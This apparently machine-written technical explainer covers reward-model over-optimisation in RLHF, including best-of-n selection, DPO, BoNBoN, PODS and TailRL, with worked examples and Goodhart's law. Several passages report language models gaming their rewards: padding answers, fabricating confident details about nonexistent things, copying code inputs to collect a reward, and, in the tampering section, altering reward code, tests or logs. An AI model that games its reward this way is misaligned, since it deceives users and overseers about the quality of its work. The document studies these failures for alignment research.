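# Training language models on their best- and worst-scored samples: the risk of over-optimising a learned reward model

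## Reward models, over-optimisation and the terms needed to discuss them

A language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Developers first train it on large amounts of text, then train it again so that its answers suit the people who use it. This second stage needs more graded answers than people can grade by hand, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a second model, the reward model, to them, and use it to grade the rest. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

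Reward models score some answers wrongly, and training a language model hard for high scores tends to favour the answers they overrate. The scores then keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the same model before this training. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which training is meant to raise. The gold reward is the quality the developers actually want.

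### A scorer that overvalues length

Suppose a user asks why bread dough rises, and the policy produces four responses. The reward model scores them accurately, except that it adds half a point for every hundred words.

| Response | Words | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct but terse | 20 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B: correct and clear | 60 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| C: fluent, wrong about the cause | 100 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
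| D: correct, then padded with repetition | 260 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The numbers are invented, but the flaw is real. Annotators choose longer responses more often than shorter ones, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on summaries that people had edited to improve them. When the edit made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found length-related bias in all five reward models it examined, but several of the newer ones penalised long answers, probably because their makers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity.

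### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Annotators usually see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward r and that

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A response has a 50% chance of being preferred to another with an equal reward, a 73% chance if its reward is one point higher, and an 88% chance if it is two points higher. In the bread case, the gold rewards imply that people would prefer the padded D to the clear B about 29% of the time, while the proxy rewards imply 52%.

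To fit the model, developers adjust its parameters to minimise the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model already trained to write summaries, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained the resulting model this way. The larger of their reward models agreed with labellers on news summaries 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also describes another design, in which the model writes out a verdict in words, and lists three uses for reward models: selecting training data, supplying the signal during training, and choosing among finished answers.

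Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so adding ten points to all four bread responses changes no predicted preference. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy under the training objective described below. So if an answer about bread scores 1.8 and an answer about tax law scores 1.2, the scores do not show that the first is better. The zero point is also a convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set it at the average score of the policy before training.

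The gold reward is harder to obtain, since it would take fresh human judgements at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. This design lets researchers measure over-optimisation without collecting fresh human judgements, but it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, a limitation that Gao and colleagues state.

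### KL divergence and the penalised objective

Researchers measure how far the policy has moved from the reference policy by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy, and the sum runs over all responses y. The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. Take a prompt with two possible responses that the reference policy gives equally often. If training moves the policy to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats. At 99% and 1% it is 0.64, and a policy that always gives the same response reaches the maximum, ln 2, about 0.69. Papers often speak of "KL distance", but the measure is not symmetric: with the two policies swapped, the 80–20 example comes to 0.22.

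The usual training objective rewards high scores and charges for drift:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses, and β sets the price of drift. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the charge. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model learned to judge. Aouad and colleagues write the same trade-off as a budget: maximise the reward while keeping the divergence below a fixed limit K.

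The penalised objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. A small β makes the reweighting severe. Suppose that the four bread responses are the only ones possible, and that the reference policy gives A, B and C 30% each and D 10%. The formula then yields these averages:

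| β | KL (nats) | Probability of D | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0 | 10% | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 25% | 1.58 | 1.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 33% | 1.71 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 48% | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 2.18 | 98% | 1.80 | 0.52 |

At first, the reweighting mostly takes probability away from A and C, which score poorly on both measures, and the length bonus does little harm. Once A and C have almost no probability left, the only way to raise the proxy reward further is to move probability from B to D. Each such move gains a tenth of a point of proxy reward and loses nine tenths of a point of gold reward. By the last row, the policy is worse than it was before training.

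*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three outputs. The worst output has the highest score and a 2% probability under the reference policy. The score still correlates with quality across ordinary samples, so the scorer would have passed a check on the reference policy's typical output.

### Direct preference optimisation

Solving the objective usually takes reinforcement learning, which samples from the policy over and over, scores the samples and adjusts the policy. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around this. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), turns the solution above inside out and writes the reward in terms of the policy:

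r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs nothing but the difference. Substituting into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

L = −log sigmoid( β · ln[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β · ln[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] ).

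A training step on this loss raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The effect is strongest on pairs where the rejected response's probability has grown more, relative to the reference policy, than the chosen one's. Because the loss depends on the difference between these changes, it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls more. If a reward model picked the pair, the loss depends on which response scored higher but not on the margin, the difference between the two scores.

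### What counts as over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means optimising the proxy reward so far that the gold reward stalls or falls while the proxy keeps rising. In the bread example, it begins at a β of about 0.25. Aouad and colleagues use a narrower definition that requires the gold reward to fall, but considerable damage can occur while the gold reward is flat. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies from three model families by reinforcement learning and found that 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward did not reflect true quality, while the gold reward levelled off. Against one of their reward models, which rewarded confident specifics, the policies learned to answer 97% to 100% of test questions with fabricated details about things that do not exist. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes the measured effect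 from a looser use of the term, which refers to the general observation that overdoing RLHF can make a model worse.

Over-optimisation also occurs when people, rather than a synthetic gold model, judge the outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

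Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, and used GPT-4 to judge the models' summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. Because there was no explicit proxy score, the researchers treated this pattern as the counterpart of over-optimisation.

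Papers often describe over-optimisation as overfitting, as Stiennon and colleagues do in the caption to their graph. Overfitting in the ordinary sense is a failure to generalise from a particular set of training pairs, and it shows up as a worse loss on new pairs from the same source. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) distinguish the two in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. They define reward overfitting as the rise in the reward model's test loss after the first pass through the data, and over-optimisation as the rise and later fall of the true reward as the policy trains.

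Overfitting a reward model can cause over-optimisation. In one example, option 1 is truly better than options 2 and 3, and the data compare 1 with 2 a thousand times but 1 with 3 only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring option 3. If it does, the fitted reward for option 3 grows without limit, and a policy trained on that reward chooses option 3. Over-optimisation can also occur without repeated fitting. In the DPO experiments, the runs with the loosest constraint on drift performed best after a single pass through only a quarter of the data, then got worse.

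Label noise may seem a more likely explanation because it is so common. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that an automatic tool flagged as possibly noisy 39% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used human preference dataset.

Noise makes a reward model worse, but over-optimisation can occur without it. The best evidence is Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which the gold model labelled every pair without noise, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and the gold reward still rose and then fell. The length bonus in the bread case could also arise without careless annotators. If longer answers really were better throughout the training data, consistent labels would teach the reward model that longer is better, and the rule would fail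 only on answers longer than any in that data.

The third confusion is with tampering, where a system interferes with the process that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of an agent that alters the source code of its reward function, or the function's output. A policy that writes padded answers is not tampering, because the reward model still runs as its developers built it and gives response D the score that its parameters produce.

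*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) recommends a more accurate reward model to address the exploitation of errors, and better-protected software, hardware and feedback to address tampering. The two problems are harder to discuss separately because "reward hacking" covers both. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list half a dozen terms that the literature uses as near-synonyms, including over-optimisation and tampering, and propose a scale from padding and flattery to rewriting tests and altering logs.

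### Training on the extremes

The reweighting formula uses the score of every response. Many training methods instead draw and score several responses to a prompt, then train the policy towards the highest-scored one, often using the lowest-scored one as an example to avoid. For the bread prompt, D is the target and A is the example to avoid. Their scores differ by 1.3 points, the widest margin among the four responses, but their gold rewards differ by only 0.1. The best answer, B, and the worst, C, are left out of the training data.

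One invented example cannot show how often this happens. A reward model with small errors might still put good answers at the top and bad ones at the bottom nearly every time, and the extremes would then be the clearest examples to train on. The question is what changes when training uses only the highest- and lowest-scored samples, and whether the greater contrast between them outweighs the greater error in their scores.

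## How the best and worst samples become training targets

The simplest way to use the highest-scored sample requires no training. A developer draws n responses to each prompt from the reference policy, scores them all and shows the user the best-of-n. This works well, but every answer takes n times as much computation to generate. Training methods try to confine the extra computation to training, so that a single response from the trained policy resembles the best-of-n. Some train on the best-of-n alone, some pair it with the worst-of-n, and some draw and score new samples throughout training.

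### How selection changes the distribution

For a given prompt, the score quantile Q(y) of a response y is the probability that a new sample from the reference policy scores no higher than y. A response with Q = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of samples. If no two responses have the same score and each response is very improbable, the quantile of a random sample is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever scores the reward model gives.

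The highest of n quantiles lies below u only if all n of them do, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives a density of n · u^(n−1), so best-of-n responses follow the distribution

π_best(y | x) = n · Q(y)^(n−1) · π_ref(y | x).

For the worst-of-n, all n quantiles lie above u with probability (1 − u)^n, which gives

π_worst(y | x) = n · (1 − Q(y))^(n−1) · π_ref(y | x).

With n = 8, best-of-n selection multiplies the probability of the top response by 8 and that of a median response by 8 · (1/2)^7, or about 0.06. No response's probability can rise by more than a factor of n. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so raising the highest score from 2 to 200 has no effect. The exponential reweighting in the penalised objective depends on the size of the score, so it has no fixed limit on how much it can raise a response's probability.

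Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, work out how often a best-of-n response scores higher than a single new sample. Each of the n + 1 responses in this comparison is equally likely to have the top score. The new sample therefore comes first with probability 1/(n + 1), and the win rate of best-of-n is n/(n + 1). The KL divergence is the average of ln(n · Q^(n−1)) over best-of-n responses. For the highest of n uniform quantiles, ln Q averages −1/n, so

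KL(π_best ‖ π_ref) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to about 1.2 nats at n = 8 and 3.2 at n = 64.

The KL formula is an upper bound for real responses because they are discrete. The exact probability that best-of-n sampling returns y is P^n − R^n, where P is the probability that a sample scores no higher than y and R is the probability that it scores strictly lower. In the bread example, the reference policy gives the padded answer D 10% of the time, so D is the best of four with probability 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. The exact divergence at n = 4 is 0.58 nats, compared with 0.64 from the formula. At n = 64 it is 2.29, compared with 3.17. The exact value cannot exceed ln 10, about 2.30, which is the divergence of a policy that always answers D. Gui and colleagues argue that the difference is negligible for long texts, because each one has a tiny probability.

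The policy with the highest possible win rate for a given divergence multiplies each reference probability by exp(c · Q(y)), where Q(y) is the sample's score quantile and the constant c sets the divergence. This is the penalised objective's solution with the quantile in place of the score. Best-of-n comes very close to this optimum. At n = 2 it wins 66.7% of comparisons, compared with 67.6% for the optimal policy with the same divergence, and the difference shrinks as n grows. A sample wins a comparison if it gets the higher score from the same reward model that did the selecting.

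### Fine-tuning on the best sample alone

The most direct way to imitate best-of-n is to treat the selected responses as ordinary training examples and maximise their probability by minimising the average of −ln π(y_best). With unlimited data, the policy that minimises this loss is π_best. Meta used best-of-n samples in a similar way to train Llama 2 in 2023.

With realistic amounts of data it does much less. Gui and colleagues found only a marginal improvement over the reference policy. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) found in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that the method gave a poor trade-off between reward and divergence. One likely reason is that the signal is small. At n = 8, moving from the reference policy to π_best improves the average log-probability of a selected response by 1.2 nats, spread over all its words. The method also doesn't use the other seven samples, although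 they have already been generated and scored.

### Best-and-worst pairs for DPO

Pairing the best of n samples with the worst gives a preference pair, which DPO can train on. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes best-and-worst pairs as the conventional choice, typically with five samples per prompt.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed public account of this method. It comes from LLM-jp, a Japanese project that trains language models from scratch and publishes the process. The team drew four responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model and had a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, grade each from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. This grade serves as the proxy reward, although the judge follows written instructions and is not a reward model fitted to comparisons. The team used the highest-graded response as the chosen one and the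 lowest-graded as the rejected one. If several responses tied for the lowest grade, it used up to two of them as rejected responses.

The team then discarded many of the pairs. They kept a helpfulness pair only if its best response scored above 6 and the margin was at least 2. For safety prompts, graded from 1 to 5, the best response had to score above 3 with a margin of at least 1. To limit length bias, they also dropped pairs in which the ratio of the two lengths exceeded 1.5. That left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The team then trained the models on these pairs using DPO for two passes with β = 0.5.

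The length rule would have removed the pair from the bread example, in which D is thirteen times as long as A. Developers can write such a rule because they already know that scorers can favour long answers, but they can't filter for a bias they haven't noticed. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, was also not independent of the model it graded, because it had generated most of the answers used in the earlier fine-tuning. If its grades favour its own style, that style could have influenced both stages.

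*LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of small models, describes a similar recipe. The developers drew five samples per conversation, added the one or two responses already in the dataset, and had a jury of language models score them all. The highest-scored response became the chosen one and the lowest-scored became the rejected one. When scores tied, the developers favoured the model's own samples over responses from elsewhere, to keep the training data close to what the policy produces. After filtering, about 700,000 conversations remained.

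*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason for this preference. For writing tasks, the developers sampled responses from their model, scored them with an in-house reward model and built pairs from the scored responses. For safety, they first tried human-written refusals as the chosen responses. The model assigned low probability to such text, and training towards it made the model refuse too often and lose earlier abilities. Using refusals that the model generated itself, with the help of an instruction, avoided both problems.

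Developers disagree about why a wide margin helps. *Olmo 3* (2025) pairs each response with a deliberately worse one, on the theory that a pair's value comes mainly from the difference in quality between its two responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen response matters much more than that of the rejected one. Selecting the best and worst samples helps on either view if the scores are right, because drawing more samples improves the best response and widens the gap between it and the worst.

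DPO sets no target for how far apart the two responses should end up. It treats the best and worst of two samples the same way as the best and worst of sixty-four, although the two pairs come from very different distributions.

### BoNBoN and the size of the gap

Gui and colleagues calculated how far apart the two responses should be if the trained policy is to match best-of-n. For any policy π, define

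gap = ln[ π(y_best) / π_ref(y_best) ] − ln[ π(y_worst) / π_ref(y_worst) ].

When π is π_best, each ratio equals n · Q^(n−1). The factor n cancels, leaving (n − 1) · [ln Q(y_best) − ln Q(y_worst)]. As before, ln Q averages −1/n for the highest of n samples. For the lowest it averages −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). Subtracting gives their theorem, which relies on the same assumptions as the densities above:

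E[gap] = (n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

| n | Win rate | KL: average log-change of the best sample | Average log-change of the worst sample | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | +0.19 | −0.81 | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | +0.64 | −4.9 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 89% | +1.2 | −16.9 | 18.2 |
| 64 | 98% | +3.2 | −295 | 298 |

Almost all of the gap comes from the worst sample. On average, the lowest of eight samples is near the 11th percentile. Best-of-eight selection would choose a response at that percentile only if none of the other seven scored higher, which makes such a response about 600,000 times rarer than under the reference policy. This has little effect on the KL divergence, which averages over the responses the new policy produces, because those almost never include the ones it has suppressed. A policy can therefore be 1.2 nats from the reference even though its probabilities for particular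 poor responses have collapsed.

The BoNBoN loss uses the theorem's value, written g(n) here, as a target:

L = α · E[ −ln π(y_best) ] + (1 − α) · E[ (gap − g(n))² ].

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the best sample. The second has the form of IPO, a relative of DPO that trains towards a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one. Developers normally choose the size of IPO's gap, but here the theorem determines it. The fine-tuning term is needed because a policy can widen the gap while making both responses less likely, a weakness that *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also finds in the DPO loss.

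The theorem determines only the average gap. Under π_best the gap varies from pair to pair, but the squared term pulls every pair's gap towards the same value, so BoNBoN only approximates best-of-n.

To test the method, Gui and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, to reply to a single message in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues and to summarise Reddit posts. They drew eight responses per prompt and trained on the best and the worst. For comparison, they ran DPO and IPO at several strengths, on both the same pairs and the original datasets. They set α to 0.005, which made the two terms contribute about equally.

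BoNBoN achieved high win rates while changing other properties of the text relatively little. DPO and IPO could reach comparable win rates, but at those settings they nearly doubled the average response length. Fine-tuning on the best samples alone produced much lower win rates, which suggests that including the worst samples lets the model learn much more from the same data.

The experiment could not have shown over-optimisation because a single reward model relabelled the original preferences, picked the best and worst samples, and decided which policy's responses won. The proxy reward and the gold reward were therefore the same. If that model overvalued some feature of the text, a policy that learned to produce the feature would have counted as better. The results show that BoNBoN imitates best-of-n selection efficiently, but not whether readers would prefer the selected responses.

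### Variational best-of-n

Amini and colleagues aimed at the same target with reinforcement learning. Their method, variational best-of-n, trains the policy to minimise its KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution. In a simplified form, which is a lower bound on the full objective, it maximises

(n − 1) · E[ ln F(y) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where F(y) is the probability that a sample from the reference policy scores lower than y. This is the penalised objective again, with ln F as the reward and β equal to 1/(n − 1). Since n is now just a setting, raising it does not require more samples. The method does need an estimate of F for each prompt, and in a test on 5,000 prompts the estimates hardly changed after 200 samples.

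Because the reward is logarithmic, moving a response from the 98th percentile to the 99th adds only 0.01 to its reward, while moving one from the first percentile to the second adds 0.69. The policy therefore gains far more by avoiding bad responses than by seeking the highest scores. Since F depends only on rank, one extremely high score cannot dominate training, whereas it could if the raw score were the reward.

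The first experiment trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the scorer. Amini and colleagues varied the strength of each method and looked for the runs that no other run beat on both win rate and divergence. Half of these runs came from variational best-of-n, 42% from DPO, and 4% each from BoNBoN and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that used the raw score. DPO had some advantage because it trained on six reviews per prompt.

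The second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, used a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model for training and a separate 6.9-billion-parameter one for evaluation. Actual best-of-n sampling, with n = 100, did best. Variational best-of-n came closest and clearly beat PPO when the policies sampled conservatively. BoNBoN and DPO were competitive only under conservative sampling. With freer sampling, their rewards fell close to or below those of the untrained reference policy.

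This is a better test than BoNBoN's, because exploiting errors found only in the smaller reward model would not have raised the policy's score from the larger one. But the two models belong to the same family, so they may share errors that this test would not detect.

### Keeping the extremes in online training

The DPO recipes and BoNBoN draw their samples once, before training, while online reinforcement learning draws new ones from the current policy at every step. In GRPO, a widely used method, the policy produces a group of responses to one prompt, called rollouts. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

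A processor can generate hundreds of rollouts in parallel, but updating the model on them takes far more memory. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces PODS, a method that generates n rollouts but trains only on the subset of m whose rewards have the largest variance. The paper proves that this subset always consists of the k highest and m − k lowest rewards, for some k. Replacing a kept rollout with an unused one whose reward is further from the subset's average on the same side cannot reduce the variance, and repeating such swaps leaves only the highest and lowest rewards. When rewards only mark answers as right or wrong and m is even, taking m/2 rollouts from each end maximises the variance.

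With m = 2, the rule keeps only the best- and worst-scored samples, which are D and A for the bread prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the two samples equal and opposite advantages, so the size of the gap between their scores has no effect, as in DPO.

Xu and colleagues tested PODS on school mathematics, harder mathematics problems and chemistry questions, with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. In every setting, PODS reached the peak accuracy of ordinary GRPO at least 1.7 times faster, and it often finished with higher accuracy. On the school mathematics problems, keeping the highest- and lowest-reward rollouts also worked better than keeping only the highest, choosing at random, or choosing evenly across the reward range. Larger groups improved results up to about 64 rollouts, but results got worse beyond 128. The researchers attribute this to slower generation and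 to additional rollouts adding less variety.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduces TailRL, a method that keeps every rollout but gives more weight to rare high rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, let p(τ) be the probability that a rollout's reward exceeds a threshold τ. The average reward is the integral of p(τ) over all thresholds. TailRL maximises the integral of ln p(τ) instead. Differentiating the logarithm gives each threshold a weight of 1/p(τ), so a threshold that one rollout in a hundred clears counts a hundred times as much as one that all of them clear. TailRL trains for best-of-k selection at all values of k at once, because its gradient is the sum, over every k, of 1/k times the gradient of the expected best-of-k reward.

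In practice, TailRL works with a finite group of rollouts. At each threshold, it divides one unit of credit equally among the rollouts whose rewards exceed that threshold, and a rollout's total credit is the sum of its shares across all thresholds. For example, four rollouts with rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 receive credits of 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.50, with an average of 0.225. The third rollout's reward is above the group average of 0.55, so a method that subtracts the average reward would encourage it slightly. TailRL discourages it because its credit is below average, and encourages only the top rollout.

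The largest effect appeared in a task in which Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, had to speed up C++ programs. The reward was 0 for an incorrect program and the speed-up over the original for a correct one, so copying the input gave a reward of 1. At the start, 2.1% of attempts were both correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO, another standard method, soon learned to copy the input. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but the best of 1,024 attempts averaged 0.98 times the original speed with GRPO and 0.96 times with RLOO. Training with TailRL led to more incorrect programs, but the average reward reached 2.92 and the best of 1,024 attempts averaged a 7.7-fold speed-up.

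On mazes, TailRL learned from starting policies that found a shortest path in only 0.01% of attempts, while GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably from the same policies. In a task that required clicking on the right part of a screenshot, TailRL was about as accurate as RLOO on a single attempt, but it needed only 4 or 8 attempts, depending on the model's size, to match RLOO's success rate over 1,024 attempts.

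### Correctness checks and learned scorers

In all of these online experiments, a program computed the reward by comparing an answer with a known solution, measuring a path or a click, or running code against tests. When a rare rollout gets a very high reward from such a check, the reward is usually accurate. A simple right-or-wrong check also gives every correct answer the same score, so drawing more samples finds more correct answers, but none with a more inflated score than the rest.

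A learned reward model gives nearly every response a different score, and a rare high score may be a scoring error. TailRL would reward that response in the same way as one that deserved its high score. If one rollout in a group of sixteen scores far above the others, it receives all of the credit for the thresholds between its score and the second-highest.

In the code experiment, the researchers timed programs on a simulated processor so that random variation in running time would not be mistaken for a speed-up. No similar step removes a reward model's errors, because those errors are part of how it scores samples. Programmatic checks can also fail, for instance when a test suite misses a bug, and the rewards in the PODS experiments included points for formatting. Xu and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with verifiable answers and note that open-ended dialogue may behave differently.

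### The case for training on extremes

Extremes are preferable even when the scorer is imperfect, partly because their scores are further apart. If scores follow a normal distribution, two random responses differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, the best and worst of five by 2.3, and the best and worst of eight by 2.8. A wider margin makes a given amount of scoring error less likely to reverse the order of the pair. Xiao and colleagues found that pairs with small margins trained policies poorly.

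Training on only the best and worst responses also uses compute efficiently. Five scored responses can form ten pairs, and training on all of them would take ten times as much compute as training on the pair with the largest score gap. Many of the other pairs would compare responses of nearly equal quality. The speedup from PODS is further evidence for this efficiency, although only for rewards that a program can check.

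In theory, best-of-n has a near-optimal win rate, meaning that for a given divergence from the reference policy, almost no other method is better at producing responses that the scorer ranks higher. This is a strong reason to imitate best-of-n when the scorer ranks responses correctly. But the result also holds when the scorer ranks them incorrectly, so best-of-n is just as efficient at raising the scores of a reward model whose highest-ranked responses are its mistakes.

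## Why extreme scores collect the reward model's errors

The case against training on extreme scores depends on four claims: the reward model scores some responses wrongly; choosing the highest score therefore favours responses it has overrated; the harm grows with the number of samples; and training on the chosen responses turns scattered scoring errors into consistent behaviour in the language model. Each claim holds only under certain conditions, and in the simplest mathematical model more selection does no harm.

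### Errors that change the ranking

A response's score is U = V + X, where V is its quality (the gold reward) and X is the scoring error. Best-of-n depends only on how responses to the same prompt are ranked, so errors matter only if they differ between those responses by enough to reorder them.

A reward model can rank most ordinary pairs of responses correctly and still make large errors on the unusual responses that selection favours. Gao and colleagues print the answers that a small reward model scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, the top answer was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among a hundred, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. "A sponge" was still among the candidates, but the reward model overrated the tornado sentence and scored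 it higher. Results for single questions are noisy, and on this one the gold reward recovered at 30,000 samples.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Scores then have variance 2, and the expected highest of n scores is √2 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

| n | Best score | Part that is quality | Part that is error |
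|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Quality and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of a high score. For other variances, Gao and colleagues prove the general formula:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

It is exact when quality and error are independent and normally distributed. It holds approximately when quality is normally distributed and the error is independent of quality and stays within a narrow range.

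This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, lists four mechanisms behind the law and calls this one regressional Goodhart. Its example is a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

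The paper also remarks that Bayesian reasoning seems to overcome this form easily. In the Gaussian case, the correction is to halve every score. This removes the overestimate of the top response's quality, but the same response still has the highest score. A correction can change which response is chosen only if some scores are less reliable than others.

On average, error lowers the worst sample's score as much as it raises the best sample's. The lowest of five scores averages −1.64, of which −0.82 is quality, so half of the 3.29-point average margin between best and worst is error. Best-and-worst pairs are still labelled much more reliably than random pairs. The scorer ranks the worse of two random responses higher 25% of the time. This happens about 8% of the time for the highest- and lowest-scored of five responses, and less than 0.1% of the time for those of a hundred.

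In this model, the selected error and the selected quality both grow with n, so more selection is always better. Gao and colleagues likewise conclude from their formula that if regressional Goodhart were the only effect, the gold reward would always rise with the proxy. In their experiments the gold reward eventually fell, so another effect must have contributed.

In the Gaussian case, the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.71 across all responses to about 0.30 among the top 1% of scores. The scorer can still find good responses, but it is poor at ordering them.

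### A rare flaw that the scorer overrates

Now suppose that 1 response in 200 has a flaw, such as an invented but impressive citation, that makes the reward model score the response above every sound one. The best-of-n response is then flawed whenever at least one of the n samples is, which has probability 1 − 0.995^n. Assume that sound responses behave as in the Gaussian case and that flawed ones have a quality of −2.

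| n | Flawed best-of-n responses | Mean quality if no response had the flaw | Mean quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 9.5% | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 39% | 1.77 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 63% | 1.94 | −0.55 |

The numbers are invented, but they reproduce over-optimisation. Quality starts at about zero, peaks at around n = 20, and then falls below where it started. A routine accuracy test would hardly detect the problem, because only 1% of random pairs contain a flawed response, so the flaw could lower measured accuracy by at most one percentage point.

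The example also supports a defence of current practice. For small n, the share of flawed targets is roughly n times the flaw's original frequency. With four to eight samples, as in the published DPO recipes, a flaw found in one response in 10,000 would appear in fewer than one target in 1,000. The concern at small n is therefore errors that are uncommon but not extremely rare.

*Embedded Agency* calls it extremal Goodhart when optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. The paper compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and considers the extremal form harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. Gao and colleagues' example is the length rule that fails only on answers longer than any in the training data. They expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the decline they measured.

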